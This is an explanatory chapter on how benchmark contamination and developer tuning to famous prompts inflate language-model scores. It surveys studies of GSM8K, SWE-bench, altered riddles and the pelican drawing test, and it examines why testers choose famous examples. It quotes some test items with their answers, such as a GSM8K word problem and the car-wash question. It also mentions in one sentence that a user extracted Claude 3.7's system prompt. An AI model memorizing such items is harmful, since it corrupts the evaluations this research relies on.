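Developers try to keep test items out of their training data. A common filter removes any document that shares long runs of words with a known test. Some test makers also put a canary string, a unique code, in their files so that developers can find and exclude them. Both methods can miss a paraphrase, and a canary string doesn't help if someone copies a solution to another site without it. Few developers let outsiders search their training data, so researchers mostly have to look for signs of contamination in how models answer.

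### New problems of the same difficulty

One method is to write new problems that match the old ones and compare a model's scores on the two sets. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* for GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school mathematics problems that OpenAI published in 2021. In a typical problem, James writes a three-page letter to each of two friends twice a week, and the model has to work out how many pages he writes in a year (624). People wrote all 1,205 problems in the new set, GSM1k, without help from a language model, and the researchers kept them private.

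The comparison is fair only if the new problems are as hard as the old ones. Zhang and colleagues matched the two sets on the estimated number of steps and the size of the answers, then ran several checks. People who saw four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 22 percent of the time, barely better than the 20 percent expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones. Two older models that could not have trained on GSM8K did about equally well on both sets.

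Some models from 2024 scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems. Nearly every model in Microsoft's Phi family and most from the French company Mistral did worse on them. The leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did about as well on both sets, and some of Anthropic's did slightly better on the new one. Even the affected models had real ability. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems.

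The leading developers may have filtered their training data more carefully, or their models may have been good enough not to need remembered answers. Zhang and colleagues favour the second explanation, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and the company is unlikely to have filtered the data for its largest model alone. A model that can already solve 95 percent of the problems can gain at most 5 points by remembering answers. The absence of a gap therefore doesn't prove that the training data were clean, but it does indicate that the old score is a fair estimate for new problems of the same kind.

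A gap also doesn't prove that a model trained on the test itself. The researchers measured how much probability each model assigned to the exact text of GSM8K, which should be higher if the model had seen it. Models that assigned it a higher probability tended to have larger gaps, but the link was loose. Math-Shepherd, one of the most affected models, assigned the text a fairly low probability. The Llemma models had almost no gap, although their public training data include a few GSM8K problems.

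A developer can raise a model's score without training it on any test items, either by training it on similar problems or by keeping whichever trial version does best on the test. Someone choosing a model may not care which of these happened, since the score is too high in either case.

### Old problems with new numbers

Writing a matched test by hand is slow. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) instead turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with blanks for names and numbers, and generated 50 versions of each. The new numbers should make little difference to a model that had learned a method, but a lot to one that had stored the answer. The table gives results for four of the 25 models.

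| Model | Original 100 problems | New versions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0% | 79.1% |
| Phi-2 | 53.0% | 41.4% |

Most models did worse on the new versions, and changing the numbers lowered their scores more than changing the names did. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested contamination as one explanation. They also hypothesized that the models were imitating reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically.

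Later work weakened both the finding and the conclusion. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the test on 20 of the open models and allowed for the fact that 50 versions of one problem are not 50 independent pieces of evidence. Only 8 models had a statistically significant change. The new versions also tended to contain larger numbers, which make the arithmetic harder, and this accounted for the change in four of the eight. For five of the eight, the change was no longer significant under any of four other prompt formats.

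A change that isn't statistically significant could still be real, because a comparison based on 100 original problems can easily miss a drop of a few points. The size of the effect also varies by model. *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, a 2025 study that changed the numbers in GSM8K problems in a similar way, found that logical errors rose by 6 points for Gemma 2 2B and by about 1 point for GPT-4o, but fell by 2 points for Llama 3.2 3B.

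The largest drops in accuracy in *GSM-Symbolic* came from adding a detail that should not affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. Some models subtracted those five from the total. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 95 to 63 percent when problems included such details, and one small model's fell by more than 65 percentage points.

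*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeated this experiment with GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The original problems with added details were not public, so a language model wrote new ones, and accuracy again fell sharply. But many of the added details could reasonably have changed the answer. In one problem, officials reviewed three of a basketball player's baskets and decided that each was worth two points instead of three.

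A second language model kept only the details that were clearly irrelevant, which left 117 of 945 problems. On those, the drop shrank to between 0 and 2 points, too small to distinguish from chance. The filter may have favoured the models, since a language model could be good at removing the details that confuse other language models. Still, the large drops of 2024 are poor evidence that models had memorized the problems, because an altered problem can reveal memorization only if a careful person would still give the intended answer.

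### Famous riddles and pictures with one change

Sometimes a wrong answer is a sign of memorization, because it is the right answer to the famous original. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) uses 30 riddles from the internet, each paired with a version that has no trick. In one, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so counting the days is enough. A model that still brings up the horse has responded to the familiar wording and missed the change.

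*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) uses famous puzzles with small edits that make the solution trivial. One puzzle involves opening and closing a row of lockers many times and counting how many end up open. Google's Gemini answered 10 to both versions, but 10 was right only for the original.

The writers were told to check that large models still got the edited puzzle wrong, and to try another edit if the models got it right. The collection therefore proves that these failures happen, but not how often. The chamber employee's questions had the opposite bias, since they happened to be only ones that the chatbot could answer.

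An altered riddle also needs a single clear answer, or a grader may mark a sensible reply as wrong. The two main annotators for *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) rewrote open-ended riddles as questions with a fixed answer format, such as a choice between two options. They tried each question on the models and looked for replies that were unexpected but technically valid.

Researchers can alter pictures in the same way. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) tested five models that accept images as well as text, using pictures of birds with three legs and mammals with five. On average, the models counted the legs correctly 2 percent of the time. They also did poorly on most of the study's other material, which included altered logos, flags and chess pieces. The study concludes that the models rely mostly on what they have learned about animals, such as that birds have two legs, and do little to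 inspect the picture.

The errors may be partly due to poor visual perception. The models did even worse on birds, whose legs are thinner, than on mammals. A model that can't detect the third leg and one that ignores it will both answer "two", so the answer alone doesn't distinguish them.

The 2 percent figure shows that a correct answer about a normal animal is very weak evidence that a model can count. A factory that wants a model to find products with a missing or extra part would learn almost nothing from seeing it count the legs of a normal dog. The figure is not an estimate of accuracy in ordinary use, because almost nobody needs to count the legs of a five-legged mammal.

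### Questions that only memory should answer

Testers can also check for recall by withholding the information a model would need to work out the answer. In a reading test, for example, a tester might paste in a famous novel and ask how it ends. The model may read the text or recall one of many published summaries. Asking the same question without the novel shows whether the model needed the text. A model has much less to recall about a newly published novel or an unpublished report.

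Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, applied the idea to SWE-bench. In the normal test, a model gets a bug report and the project's code, and writes a fix that has to pass tests it can't see. Liang and colleagues gave ten models only the bug report and the name of the project, and asked which file contained the bug. They used four sets of reports from Python projects. One came from SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 tasks that developers often use to advertise their models. The averages in the last column are calculated from the individual scores.

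| Source of the bug reports | OpenAI's o3 | Average of ten models |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 76% | 67% |
| Other SWE-bench tasks | 69% | 64% |
| Mostly newer reports from the same projects | 59% | 50% |
| Other popular projects | 55% | 50% |

o3 named the right file for 76 percent of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified and 55 percent of those in projects that SWE-bench does not use. A model that has learned how a popular project is organized can often guess the file from the bug report, as an experienced programmer could. Some reports mention the file. Without those reports, o3 scored 70 percent on SWE-bench Verified and 47 percent on the other projects. Only the difference of 21 to 23 points is therefore reason to suspect that o3 remembered the test.

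Liang and colleagues attribute the pattern partly to memory of particular tasks and partly to a bias towards the 12 projects. The averages fit the first explanation better. The models did no better on newer bugs from the same 12 projects than on bugs from other projects, so their advantage seems limited to the older, more widely copied tasks.

Comparing a model's performance on old and new items is an imperfect test for memorization, because the items can differ in more than whether the model saw them in training. Programmers move and rename files, and the easy bugs in a mature project may already be fixed. A drop on newer items is stronger evidence of memorization if it starts when the model's training data end and the difficulty stays the same.

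The researchers also gave models the lines of code that came just before each fix and asked them to continue the code. Claude 4 Opus reproduced at least one piece of the official fix exactly in 32 percent of SWE-bench Verified tasks, and o3-mini did so in 12 percent. This is more direct evidence of memorization, although a short piece of code can match by chance.

None of these experiments measures how much memorization raises a model's score on the real test. A model that has memorized the name of the faulty file might also have been able to find it by searching the code. A high score can also come without memorization if the task itself includes the answer. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) describes an earlier check of 251 fixes that one system wrote for SWE-bench tasks. The check found that in a third of cases, the bug report already contained the complete solution.

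### Famous code in disguise

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on the score in *Schrödinger's Code Repository* by disguising the projects in SWE-bench Verified and having models fix the same bugs. They reworded the bug reports, renamed files and functions, changed the order of the code within files, and rewrote the code near the bug so that it did the same thing in a different way. For example, they might change "QuerySet" to "LedgerSuite" everywhere. The programs still ran as before and had the same bugs.

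| Model | Original code | Disguised code | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 8.4 points |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11.2 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 6.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | 14.4 points |

The figures for Gemini cover only the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of contamination, so its score would probably fall less on the full test. For the other three models, renaming caused most of the drop, lowering scores by 6 to 7 points on its own. Rewording the bug report didn't change the scores of two of them and lowered the third's by 2 points. The advantage seems to come more from recognizing the code than the question.

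The models also took more steps on the disguised code. In one task from Django, a popular tool for building websites, a model took 37 steps to fix the original code and 217 to reach the same fix in the disguised version. More than 80 percent of the extra steps the researchers analysed went on finding and understanding the relevant code.

Disguise could make a task harder even for a model that had never seen the project. Programmers choose names that describe what the code does, and "LedgerSuite" is a misleading name for a set of database queries. Chen and colleagues checked this with 110 bugs reported after the release of GPT-5.4-mini. That model solved 17.3 percent of them with or without the disguise, and the disguise increased its number of steps by 8 percent, compared with 76 percent on SWE-bench Verified.

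This check is useful but small. GPT-5.4-mini solved only 19 of the 110 tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, the disguise reduced the number of tasks it solved by about a quarter. The same proportional drop here would be only four or five tasks, which could go unnoticed because of chance variation. The researchers also ran the check on only one model. The results are good but not conclusive evidence that most of the 6 to 14 points came from familiarity.

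Part of that familiarity is legitimate. A company whose programmers work on Django benefits from a model that has learned Django's code, and the original score may be the better guide for that company. The disguised score is more relevant to a company with private code that no model has seen.

### Why OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having programmers remove faulty tasks from the original test. It abandoned the test in February 2026, after the best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives contamination as one reason. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to see what they could recall about each task. All three reproduced the official fix or exact details of the description for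 at least some tasks. For one task, Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced both from the identification number alone.

GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the information provided. One of them required a setting called "edit_only", which the task description did not ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django may have added this setting around version 4.1. The 31 tasks are worth 6 points out of 100 on the full test, which gives a rough idea of how much prior exposure could have added to GPT-5.2's score, although some solutions may have been lucky guesses.

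OpenAI's other reason is that faulty tests can make scores too low. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently and found serious flaws in 59 percent of them. Some hidden tests rejected correct fixes because they didn't use a particular function name, and others checked for features that the description never mentioned. About 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16 percent, were therefore faulty, so a very good programmer who had never seen the test might score no more than about 84 percent. Memorization could raise a model's score of 81 percent while faulty tests lower it, and the score doesn't show the size of either effect. The research group Epoch AI now labels the test "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

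OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, in its place. According to the software company Tessl, the new test has 1,865 longer tasks from public, held-out and commercial codebases. The code most companies would ask a model to work on is much more like private commercial code than a famous open-source project. When OpenAI checked the new test for contamination, it found fewer and milder cases, and no model reproduced a complete fix.

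But a lower score on a private codebase doesn't by itself prove that memorization raised the public score. The private code may be larger, less well documented or harder to fix. The tasks may also be faulty. OpenAI's later audit, *Separating signal from noise*, estimates that about 30 percent of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken. To isolate memorization, researchers would have to match the public and private tasks as carefully as Zhang and colleagues matched their mathematics problems.

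### Public and private questions with the same score

Test makers can also publish some of their questions and keep the rest private. If models have learned the public questions, they should do better on those. Artificial Analysis made this comparison for 86 models when it launched AA-Omniscience v1.1, its closed-book test of factual questions, in October 2026. The models' net scores, on a scale from −100 to 100, averaged 0.2 points lower on the public questions than on the private ones, and the correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.991.

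The 0.2-point difference is more informative than the correlation. If every model had gained 10 points on the public questions, the correlation would have been just as high, but the averages would have been 10 points apart. The actual averages were almost identical, so publishing the questions does not seem to have raised scores for models in general. One or two models could still have gained a lot without changing the average much, but the high correlation makes many such gains unlikely.

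The comparison can only detect an advantage from having seen the published questions, not an advantage from the questions being about famous subjects. It also provides little evidence about bug fixing, where the public material includes long solutions that a model would otherwise have to work out.

### How large is the inflation?

The best estimates come from comparisons that keep the difficulty about the same and change only how familiar the items are.

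| Kind of test | Models | Estimated inflation |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, old and newly written problems | Most affected models of 2024 | Up to 8 points |
| School mathematics, old and newly written problems | Leading models of 2024 | About 0 |
| Bugs in famous projects, original and disguised code | Four models of 2025 and 2026 | 6 to 14 points |
| Factual questions, public and private | 86 models in October 2026 | About 0 on average |

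The largest gaps in the table belong to recent models. A model's age seems to matter less than whether it still finds the task difficult. The leading models of 2024 could solve nearly all school mathematics problems, so remembering answers could add little to their scores. The four models in the bug-fixing study failed on 27 to 55 percent of the original tasks, so familiarity could help them much more. The study did not include any of the strongest models of late 2026, which may lose less when the code is disguised.

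These figures estimate cₖ − aₖ, the term in the spot-check error formula for how much better a model does on the items the tester used than on others of the same kind. Most are smaller than the gaps between famous and obscure subjects, such as the 8 to 25 points for GPT-5's descriptions. So for a chatbot that answers factual questions, the tester's choice of subjects will usually distort the result more than leaked questions will.

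A single famous item can be far more misleading than these averages suggest. A published test has hundreds of items, and a model would solve many of them without having seen them. But if the test is a single ancient riddle, the whole result can come from memory.

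## Do developers tune models to famous prompts?

A prompt can now become famous in a few days. Developers can see which prompts people are sharing, and they know that many of those people will try them on the next model. A developer could train a model to do well on those prompts in particular, which would make it look better than it is. Most of the evidence on whether developers do this comes from changing a famous prompt slightly and comparing the results.

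### How a pelican became a yardstick

Simon Willison, a programmer and blogger, started one of the best-known informal tests in October 2024. In *Pelicans on a bicycle* (2024), he gave 16 models the prompt "Generate an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle". The SVG format stores a drawing as code, so a model that produces only text can draw by writing out shapes and their positions. Willison chose the subject partly because he was fairly sure no such drawings were online for a model to have learned from.

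Willison, in *2025 in LLMs so far, illustrated by Pelicans on Bicycles*, counted 30 significant model releases in six months and found the usual scores and leaderboards unsatisfying. A drawing of a pelican on a bicycle is easier to judge, because anyone can see whether the bicycle has a frame. He kept posting pelicans for new models, and developers began to post their own. In February 2026, Google's Jeff Dean promoted Gemini 3.1 Pro with a video that included a cycling pelican, as Willison (2026) reported in *Gemini 3.1 Pro*. OpenAI's launch video for GPT-6 Astra in September also included a pelican, according to Willison, in *163 posts tagged “pelican-riding-a-bicycle”*.

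Readers often asked Willison how he knew that developers weren't training for his test. Willison (2025), in *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?*, replied that they would get caught. If a model drew an excellent pelican on a bicycle, he would try other animals on other vehicles, and much worse results would give the developer away. He added that the best pelicans still looked "laughably awful", so any such training was not going well. An OpenAI employee, Aidan McLaughlin, had also denied it: "we do not hill climb on svg art". (To hill climb is to adjust a model repeatedly to raise one score.)

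Willison used this check in April 2026, after Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a small Chinese model running on his laptop, drew a better pelican than Anthropic's much larger Claude Opus 4.7. *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on my laptop drew me a better pelican* (Willison, 2026) describes how he then asked both models for a flamingo on a unicycle, a prompt he had kept secret. He preferred Qwen's drawing again and concluded that its developer was probably not cheating. But when a Hacker News user called Topfi asked the same two models for a sloth on a skateboard, Qwen's sloth was barely recognizable and Claude's was far better.

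Each of them compared one drawing from each model, so the difference could be luck. It could also be that practice on pelicans and bicycles carries over to flamingos and unicycles, which look similar, but not to sloths and skateboards. Settling this requires testing many combinations, with several drawings of each.

### Castillo's grid

In *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?*, Castillo (2026) ran that larger test in July 2026. He combined eight animals (pelican, flamingo, heron, otter, raccoon, antelope, whale and cat) with six vehicles (bicycle, unicycle, skateboard, scooter, plane and boat). This gave 48 prompts with almost the same wording, including the famous one. Seven models from different developers drew each combination three times, making 1,008 drawings.

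Another model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, rated every drawing from 1 to 5 for the animal, the vehicle and how well the two went together, and Castillo averaged the three ratings. Pelicans came sixth of the eight animals and bicycles fifth of the six vehicles, and the pelican on a bicycle came 42nd of the 48 combinations.

A low rank doesn't rule out tuning, because a pelican on a bicycle may be very hard to draw. A model might have gone from terrible to merely poor. Castillo therefore used a regression, a statistical method that here splits each score into parts:

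score = model + combination + pelican boost + bicycle boost + pair boost + chance

The first part is how well the model draws in general. The second is how hard that animal and vehicle are to draw together, estimated from all seven models. The pelican and bicycle boosts measure whether a model does unusually well on all its pelicans or all its bicycles. The pair boost measures any further advantage on a pelican riding a bicycle. All three boosts compare a model with the average of the seven.

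No model had a statistically significant pair boost. The largest was 0.35 points, for Z.ai's GLM-5.2, with a p-value of 0.12, meaning that chance would produce a difference at least that large about 12 percent of the time if the model had no real boost. The pelican boosts were all between −0.11 and 0.14 points. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash had a bicycle boost of 0.27 points with a p-value of 0.022, which would pass the usual 5 percent threshold if it were the only test. But seven models with three boosts each make 21 tests, so chance would produce roughly one result below that threshold even if no developer had tuned anything.

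Castillo also looked for signs that models were reproducing a stored picture. All 21 pelicans on bicycles faced right, the only combination for which this was true. However, 78 percent of all pelicans and 81 percent of all bicycles also faced right, and two other combinations did so in 20 of 21 images. The props in the famous scene weren't unusually fixed either. For example, every flamingo on a boat came with a sun, though developers aren't suspected of training models on that scene.

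The experiment can rule out only a large effect. The margin of error on each boost averaged about ±0.6 points on a 1-to-5 scale, so a half-point boost could easily have gone unnoticed. Halving the margin would take about four times as many drawings and cost roughly $320, compared with the $80 Castillo spent. He also did little to check the judge's ratings against human ones. A consistent bias toward one model's style would raise that model's scores across the whole grid without changing its boosts, but erratic ratings could hide a real boost.

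Because the regression compares each model with the average, it would also miss a boost that all seven shared. If every developer had tuned to the pelican equally, the combination would look easier to draw than it is. The rankings are some evidence against a large shared boost. The pelican ranked sixth among the animals and its vehicle fifth among the vehicles, so without a boost the combination should rank near the bottom, as it did.

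The results apply only to the seven models tested, which did not include the small Qwen model that Topfi criticized. In a post also titled *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?*, Willison (2026) praised the experiment and called his own earlier checks random spot checks.

### Using a grid on other prompts

The method works for any famous prompt with parts that can be swapped. The tester changes one part at a time, keeps the rest of the wording, and runs each version several times. The scores on the other versions predict the score on the famous one. Suppose a model averages 4.0 points across the whole grid of versions, 3.7 on those with pelicans and 3.6 on those with bicycles. Pelicans lower its score by 0.3 points and bicycles by 0.4, so a pelican on a bicycle should score about 3.3. A score of 3.3 would not be suspicious, even if it was the highest of any model on that prompt, but a score of 4.3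 would be a full point higher than predicted.

The other versions have to be about as hard as the famous one, or the tester has to estimate how hard they are. Small choices of wording can change a prompt's difficulty. Castillo wrote "plane" instead of "airplane", and some models drew an animal standing on a flat surface. The regression could adjust for this because all seven models received the same 48 prompts. Someone testing a single model couldn't tell a badly worded prompt from a real weakness.

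### Strawberry and cranberry

For years people tested chatbots by asking how many r's there are in "strawberry". Many models said two, although there are three. The usual explanation is that a model receives text in fragments instead of letters. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (Rabe, Clymo and Dong, 2026) shows that GPT-4 can receive the word as "str", "aw" and "berry".

In December 2025, Dataconomy reported that ChatGPT still counted two r's in "strawberry" after the release of GPT-5.2. On 28 April 2026, ChatGPT's official account on X announced that it could "at long last" answer correctly. Users replied with "cranberry", which also has three r's. 9to5Google's *ChatGPT finally knows how many ‘R’s are in ‘strawberry’* reported that the chatbot repeatedly counted one. A TechRadar reporter got three for "strawberry" and two for "cranberry" (*ChatGPT just announced it can finally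 pass the simple …*, 2026). Both outlets raised the possibility that OpenAI had hard-coded the answer to the "strawberry" question.

Cranberry is a good comparison for strawberry because its r's should be no harder to count. It has the same number of r's and is one letter shorter. *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (2024) found that older models' errors depended strongly on the length of the word and on how many letters it repeats, but not significantly on how common the word is.

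Still, a model can get strawberry right and cranberry wrong even if its developers never tuned it to the strawberry question. Rabe and colleagues trained two small models on the same text and gave one of them extra information about how each fragment is spelled. That model correctly answered 3 for strawberry, while the other answered 2. But on 2,450 counting questions about many words and letters, the model with the spelling information was right only 27 percent of the time. A model that counts correctly only some of the time may happen to do so for strawberry.

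The users who replied to ChatGPT's announcement were also looking for failures, and words that the chatbot counted correctly made less interesting posts. The evidence of a fix for one word would be stronger if the model nearly always got "strawberry" right over many attempts but did much worse on similar words chosen in advance.

### Walking to the car wash

The same announcement covered a newer question. Early in 2026, a Mastodon user told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, and asked whether to walk or drive. All four told him to walk, which was wrong because he needed the car there to wash it. His post drew 943 comments on Hacker News, according to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026).

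Some results predate the announcement. Opper, a company that sells access to many models, put the question to 53 of them, and 42 wrongly said "walk". Wunderlich, in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, then asked each model ten more times. Eleven had been right the first time, but only five were right in all ten repeats, and one of the eleven was wrong every time. OpenAI's GPT-5 was right 7 times out of 10, and the newer GPT-5.2 was never right. Of 10,000 people who answered the same question, 71.5 percent chose "drive".

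After the announcement, 9to5Google found that ChatGPT answered correctly, but TechRadar's reporter, using GPT-5.5, still got "walk". When a model's answers vary this much between runs, comparing one try before a supposed fix with one try afterward can't show whether anything changed.

An early study came close to using a grid. *The Model Says Walk* (2026) put the car wash question and two similar scenarios to seven models, in six wordings each, and compared the probabilities the models gave to "walk" and "drive". Six of the models wrongly preferred "walk" in every wording of the car wash question. Their 9 right answers, out of 108, all came from the less famous scenarios. The seventh model was right on all six car wash wordings and on 10 of the other 12 prompts. None of this suggests that developers had tuned these models to the famous question, but the study appeared only weeks after the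 question spread. It is mainly useful as a baseline for testing later models.

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) has a much larger set of such questions. It contains 1,145 requests that common sense should rule out, such as fuelling an electric car at a petrol station, with added numbers that invite a calculation. Claude Opus 4.6 handled 44.5 percent of them correctly, although it had passed the famous question ten times out of ten in Opper's test. This set is less suitable for measuring how much better models do on the famous question, because the researchers rewrote requests that a strong model had answered correctly and kept versions that it got wrong, which probably made the set harder than the original question.

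### Three explanations for a good answer

When a model improves on a famous prompt, the developer may have tuned it to that prompt, public discussion of the prompt may have entered the training data, or the model may have improved in general. The developer may also have tuned it to that whole type of task, which is broader than tuning to one prompt but narrower than general improvement. Comparing the model's results on the famous prompt with its results on other prompts narrows down the possibilities.

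| Cause | Famous prompt | Similar prompts | Unrelated tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning to one prompt | Better | Little change | Little change |
| Public discussion in the training data | Better | Little change | Little change |
| Tuning to a type of task | Better | Better | Little change |
| General improvement | Better | Better | Better |

The first two rows are identical, so a grid can't show whether a developer acted deliberately, but the kind of answer provides a clue. Public discussion of the car wash question includes the correct answer, which is one word long, so a model could easily learn it from ordinary web text. When TechRadar's reporter tried the question on xAI's chatbot Grok, it gave the right answer and added that the question had become a popular test. That discussion must have been in Grok's training data or in the results of a web search.

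A good drawing is harder for a model to pick up this way, because it takes many lines of code and most published pelicans are poor. Some are deliberately misleading. Willison's *scosman/pelicans_riding_bicycles* (2026) describes a joke collection that labels a bear on a snowboard as a pelican riding a bicycle, in the hope that developers will train on it.

The best-documented deliberate fix targeted a type of task. In 2025 a user got Claude 3.7 to reveal its system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before a conversation starts. Drew Breunig analysed it and found instructions to number each letter before giving a count, and to quote every condition of a classic puzzle word for word in case someone had changed one. Both instructions were gone from Claude 4's system prompt, yet the new model still counted the r's in strawberry correctly. Breunig infers that Anthropic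 had moved the fixes into post-training. The letter-counting instruction covered every word, so if it worked, a correct answer about strawberry would have been a fair sign that it also helped with other words, such as cranberry.

Google seems to have done something similar with drawing. Its February video also featured a frog on a penny-farthing, a giraffe in a tiny car and a dachshund driving a stretch limousine. In October 2026, Willison wrote that Google was the only developer he knew to have worked specifically on SVG. Castillo's experiment could not detect such work, because the work would raise a model's scores on all 48 combinations.

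That kind of training helps people who want drawings, but it makes the pelican a worse guide to a model's other abilities. Willison had noticed that models that drew better pelicans were usually more useful overall. In April 2026 he wrote that this pattern no longer held. Qwen had drawn a better pelican and a better flamingo than Claude, but he very much doubted that Qwen, which he was running on his laptop, was the more useful model.

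## Why do testers choose famous examples and trust the result?

A tester has to mark the answers she gets, so she needs questions whose answers she already knows or can check quickly. This helps explain why so many people ask for a drawing of a pelican on a bicycle, since anyone can tell at a glance whether it has gone wrong. The chamber of commerce's employee can mark an answer about the president of France without looking anything up, but if the answer is about a firm she has never heard of, she might have to phone the firm.

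### Questions that a tester can mark

The best evidence that people test on what they know comes from astronomy. In 2024, Hyk, McCormick and colleagues gave astronomers a chatbot that searched 300,000 astrophysics papers before answering (*From Queries to Criteria*, 2025). Over four weeks, 35 people sent it 368 questions. The researchers then interviewed 11 of them, and nine said they had asked about things they already knew, mainly in their own specialism. One had asked about data they knew to be in one of their own papers. Others had no particular answer in mind but trusted themselves to spot a bad one. Three described questions that came from their actual work.

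The interviews support the claim that testers choose questions whose answers they can check, but not the further claim that this leads them to famous subjects. An astronomer's own paper isn't famous, and the chamber's employee could have asked about a local firm, since she presumably knows who runs some of them.

That further step is an inference, though a fairly safe one for people testing outside their own field. People and models both learn facts through repetition, so when a tester knows an answer, the model is likely to get it right too. This can inflate the score even when the test starts from real questions. Take the invented model from the first section, which is right 69.5 percent of the time in use. Suppose a tester draws questions at random from real use but throws out those she can't mark. She knows the answers to 90 percent of the famous ones, 30 percent of the middling ones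 and 5 percent of the obscure ones. The model will get 84 percent of the remaining questions right.

Testers can't check answers quickly for some kinds of work. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams that build agents, AI systems that carry out a task in several steps using other software. Teams whose agents write code can run the code and its tests, but a team whose agent helps clinicians get insurance approval may learn of a mistake only when it costs money or delays a patient's approval. A tester in that position has a strong reason to use questions with well-known answers, although the interviews don't record whether anyone did.

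Famous examples probably also come to mind first. Someone with ten seconds to think of a court case will most likely name one she has heard of many times. This too is an inference, though a plausible one, and there is some evidence that testers often choose differently. In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 volunteers, nearly all with a technical background, about "vibe-testing", or judging a model informally by trying one's own prompts on it. They found that 82 percent had done it. Of those who answered a question about what they typically did, 73.5 percent said they tried tasks from their own work, and 39 percent said they used a small set of personal test prompts. Only 18 percent had a "golden prompt" that they always used to judge a model quickly.

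These volunteers came from social media and used AI nearly every day, so they may test more carefully than most people. The published results also omit the prompts, so some of the personal ones could be famous riddles. Still, a programmer who tries last week's bug on a new model is using something close to an ordinary case, and the result is a reasonable guide to whether the model suits her. The result is a worse guide when the tester is choosing for other people. For example, the chamber's employee could try the chatbot on her own letters and spreadsheets and still learn nothing about how it answers visitors.

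### How organizations test before release

Informal checks are common among people who build AI products for others. Between February and May 2025, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 people who were building products on existing language models, in fields such as healthcare, law and education (*Results-Actionability Gap*, 2026). Twelve described starting with "vibe checks", but only three of the twelve could explain at all clearly what these involved. Most of the 19 also had other evidence, with 17 collecting feedback from users, 15 working with experts in the field and 13 running automated tests.

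Thirteen had trouble deciding how to evaluate their product. Some found it hard to imagine what users would ask, and some tested only the "happy path", where everything goes as the designer intended. One said that teams sometimes launched a product without evaluating it. Another, who designed voice systems for vehicles, said that early in a project the aim is to make the best possible case for it inside the company, and that user tests matter only as far as they help with that. A team in this position has an obvious motive to demonstrate the system on questions it expects the system to get right.

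van der Maden and colleagues defend the informal check. In their view it catches qualities that standard scores miss, and it helps a team to work out what to measure. One participant, for instance, used a few hand-written prompts to find out what to look for, then generated many more responses under different settings and had users rate them. That seems right as far as it goes. A few famous questions do little harm at the start of an evaluation, but a team that stops there has no estimate of accuracy on anything else.

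Larger companies also do much of their testing by hand. The same paper summarizes Nahar and colleagues' study of Microsoft teams, which drew on 26 interviews and 332 survey responses. The teams put 76.6 percent of their testing effort into manual work, and only 36.3 percent had proper ways to evaluate their systems.

Of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed in 2025, 15 had no fixed set of test tasks with expected answers. They relied on user feedback, monitoring the system in use, and comparing results from different versions given to different users. In the researchers' survey, 86 responses concerned systems already in use or on trial. Of these, 31 included an answer to the question about evaluation methods, and 74 percent of those 31 reported having people check the system's outputs.

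In many of these systems, an expert approves each output before anyone acts on it, and so sees ordinary cases all day. That 74 percent is therefore not the share of teams that rely on spot checks. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025) describes a practice closer to a spot check, in which developers change a model's instructions, then look at a handful of outputs to get a feel for the effect.

These samples are small and include only people whom researchers could reach and who agreed to take part. They are still good evidence that many teams judge a system on a few hand-picked items, but none of the studies recorded how famous those items were.

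### From one answer to the next question

A spot check does damage only if the tester concludes too much from it. Vafa and colleagues studied that step directly. They use the term human generalization function for the way people get from an answer they have seen to a forecast about a question they have not asked. For a model f, the function is written

b(x | x′, f)

and it stands for the probability that a person gives to f answering question x correctly after seeing its answer to another question, x′. In the chamber's case, x′ is the question about the president of France and x is the one about the plumbing firm on Mill Road.

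To measure the function, the researchers took questions from 79 tasks in two standard tests covering subjects such as mathematics, law and literature. A participant first estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer one question correctly, then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise the estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements.

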